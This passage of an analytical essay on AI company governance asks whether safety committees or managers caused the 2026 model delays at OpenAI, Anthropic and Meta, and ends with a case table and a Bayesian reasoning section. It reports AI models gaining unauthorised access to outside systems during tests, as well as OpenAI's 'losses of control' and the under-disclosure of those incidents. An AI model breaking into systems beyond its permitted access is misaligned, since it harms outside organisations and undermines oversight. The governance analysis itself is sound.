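Politics may have influenced the decision too. It came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, while technology companies faced new pressure to answer for the misuse of their models (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). OpenAI's researchers had raised the security concerns, and Jain announced the delay. No public information shows whether the SSC, which now includes Christiano, requested the delay, supported it or had no need to act.

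### Managers at Anthropic and Meta hold back

Anthropic and Meta have also given up some business for safety reasons, with no known intervention by a separated body. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This gave defenders of important software some time to repair it before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic could have earned more, at least at first, by selling access to everyone.

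But a restricted release gives up less revenue than no release. The selected organisations could still become paying customers, and the publicity made Anthropic's model seem too powerful for ordinary sale. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted the model. Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may have supported the restriction privately, but it has no publicly known role in the decision.

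Anthropic's pauses are harder to classify. In July, it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

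Anthropic's six-week delay to training new frontier models was a larger sacrifice. If no safety incident prompted it, as the company said, it is a rare example of a developer slowing down without one. The delay is also somewhat at odds with what Anthropic told investors. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which a company selling shares has good reason to do.

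Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and the delay supported his argument that companies can restrain themselves. One of Meta's models had also reportedly broken into another company's systems during testing. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a late model costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so no board committee could have imposed the delay on him for long.

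Managers can be cautious without a committee forcing them, so a critic of separation could reasonably conclude that the chief executive's character and interests matter more than the board's structure. But managers can also end a delay they chose themselves, and separation is meant for when they want to go ahead.

### The cases compared

| Case | Commercial stake | Who decided | Known action by a separated body | Other explanations |
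|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | A share sale at an $86 billion valuation; future funding | The nonprofit's board, then staff, Microsoft and investors | The board dismissed him, then gave way | Distrust of Altman; the board's poor preparation |
| Delays Kolter described, dates unknown | Unknown | The SSC requested them and management complied | Two formal requests, plus delays from questions | The delays may have cost little |
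| Restarted tests at OpenAI, July 2026 | Possible delay to later products | Security and research staff | None known | Staff didn't connect the warnings |
| OpenAI's summer pauses, 2026 | Research time; delay to Astra | Management | The SSC oversaw the incident review | Danger to OpenAI's own systems; fear of lawsuits |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's leading product | Management | None disclosed | The safeguards may have been good enough |
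| OpenAI's 11-day pause, September 2026 | Research time | Management | None disclosed | Repeated incidents; official investigations |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 2026 | One model among several | Management | None disclosed | Product defects; government pressure |
| Claude Mythos Preview restricted, April 2026 | Wider sales | Anthropic's management | None known | Scarce computing power; publicity |
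| Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | Research time; a later next model | Anthropic's management | None known | Its own incidents; rivals also slowing down |
| Muse delayed, 2026 | Small beside Meta's advertising income | Meta's management | None known | An unfinished product; opposition to regulation |

### Why the causes remain uncertain

The table contains fewer independent cases than rows. Four of OpenAI's decisions came within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic and Meta made some of theirs during the same alarming summer. The alarm may explain most of the restraint. The cases are also weak evidence of what these companies will do in a quiet year when a rival has just taken the lead.

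Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. According to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to the state. The two counts may not use the same definition, and the state has an interest in making the gap look large. But if the counts are comparable, someone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

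Members of Congress have also complained that OpenAI withheld information about the attack. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, wrote that the company had "redacted many important details" from its account, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Rep. Casar's office published a letter telling OpenAI its answers were insufficient because it hadn't released the agents' logs. The redactions make it harder to check the company's account of who knew what, though some may be justified because logs of a successful attack could teach others how to repeat it.

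Companies announce when they delay a model, but they rarely disclose internal disputes that ended in a launch. If a safety researcher asks for a month and gets a week, the public sees only the launch. A list of known cases will therefore make developers look more cautious than they are.

A lack of vetoes can't show that the SSC is weak. Suppose managers at one company fear their safety committee and fix nine out of ten serious problems before it meets. At another company, managers ignore the problems and the committee approves everything. The first committee will rarely refuse a model and the second never will, so the two will look almost the same from outside.

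Even a visible delay may reveal little. Suppose that after an accident like the one in July, a company with a powerful safety committee would pause 95% of the time. A company with a useless committee would still pause 90% of the time, because it would fear lawsuits, bad publicity and further damage to its own systems. Someone who began with even odds on which kind of company OpenAI was, and then saw it pause, should raise the probability of a powerful committee from 50% to only

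0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

The timing gives a little evidence about whether outside pressure caused OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI halted much of its research in July, before a coalition of states demanded answers in August and before Hawley and California announced their investigations in September. OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen all three, but fear of further accidents is the simpler explanation for the July halt. By the time the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it faced all three and a meeting at the White House, so government pressure is a more plausible cause of that decision than of the July halt.

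OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A visible pause might reassure investors who feared another accident, or worry those who were counting on growth. Since the company could expect some benefit from appearing careful, we can't tell from its public statements how much it was willing to sacrifice.

A delay that nobody outside the company had demanded would be much stronger evidence that the committee has power. If a powerful committee would order such a delay 60% of the time and a useless one only 10%, the same observer should go from 50% to 86% confidence that the committee is powerful. The two delays Kolter described may be of this kind, because he testified about them two months before the Hugging Face attack. They could therefore be stronger evidence about separation than all of OpenAI's announcements that summer. The most useful facts about each delay would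 be the planned launch date, the committee's reason and the actual release date.
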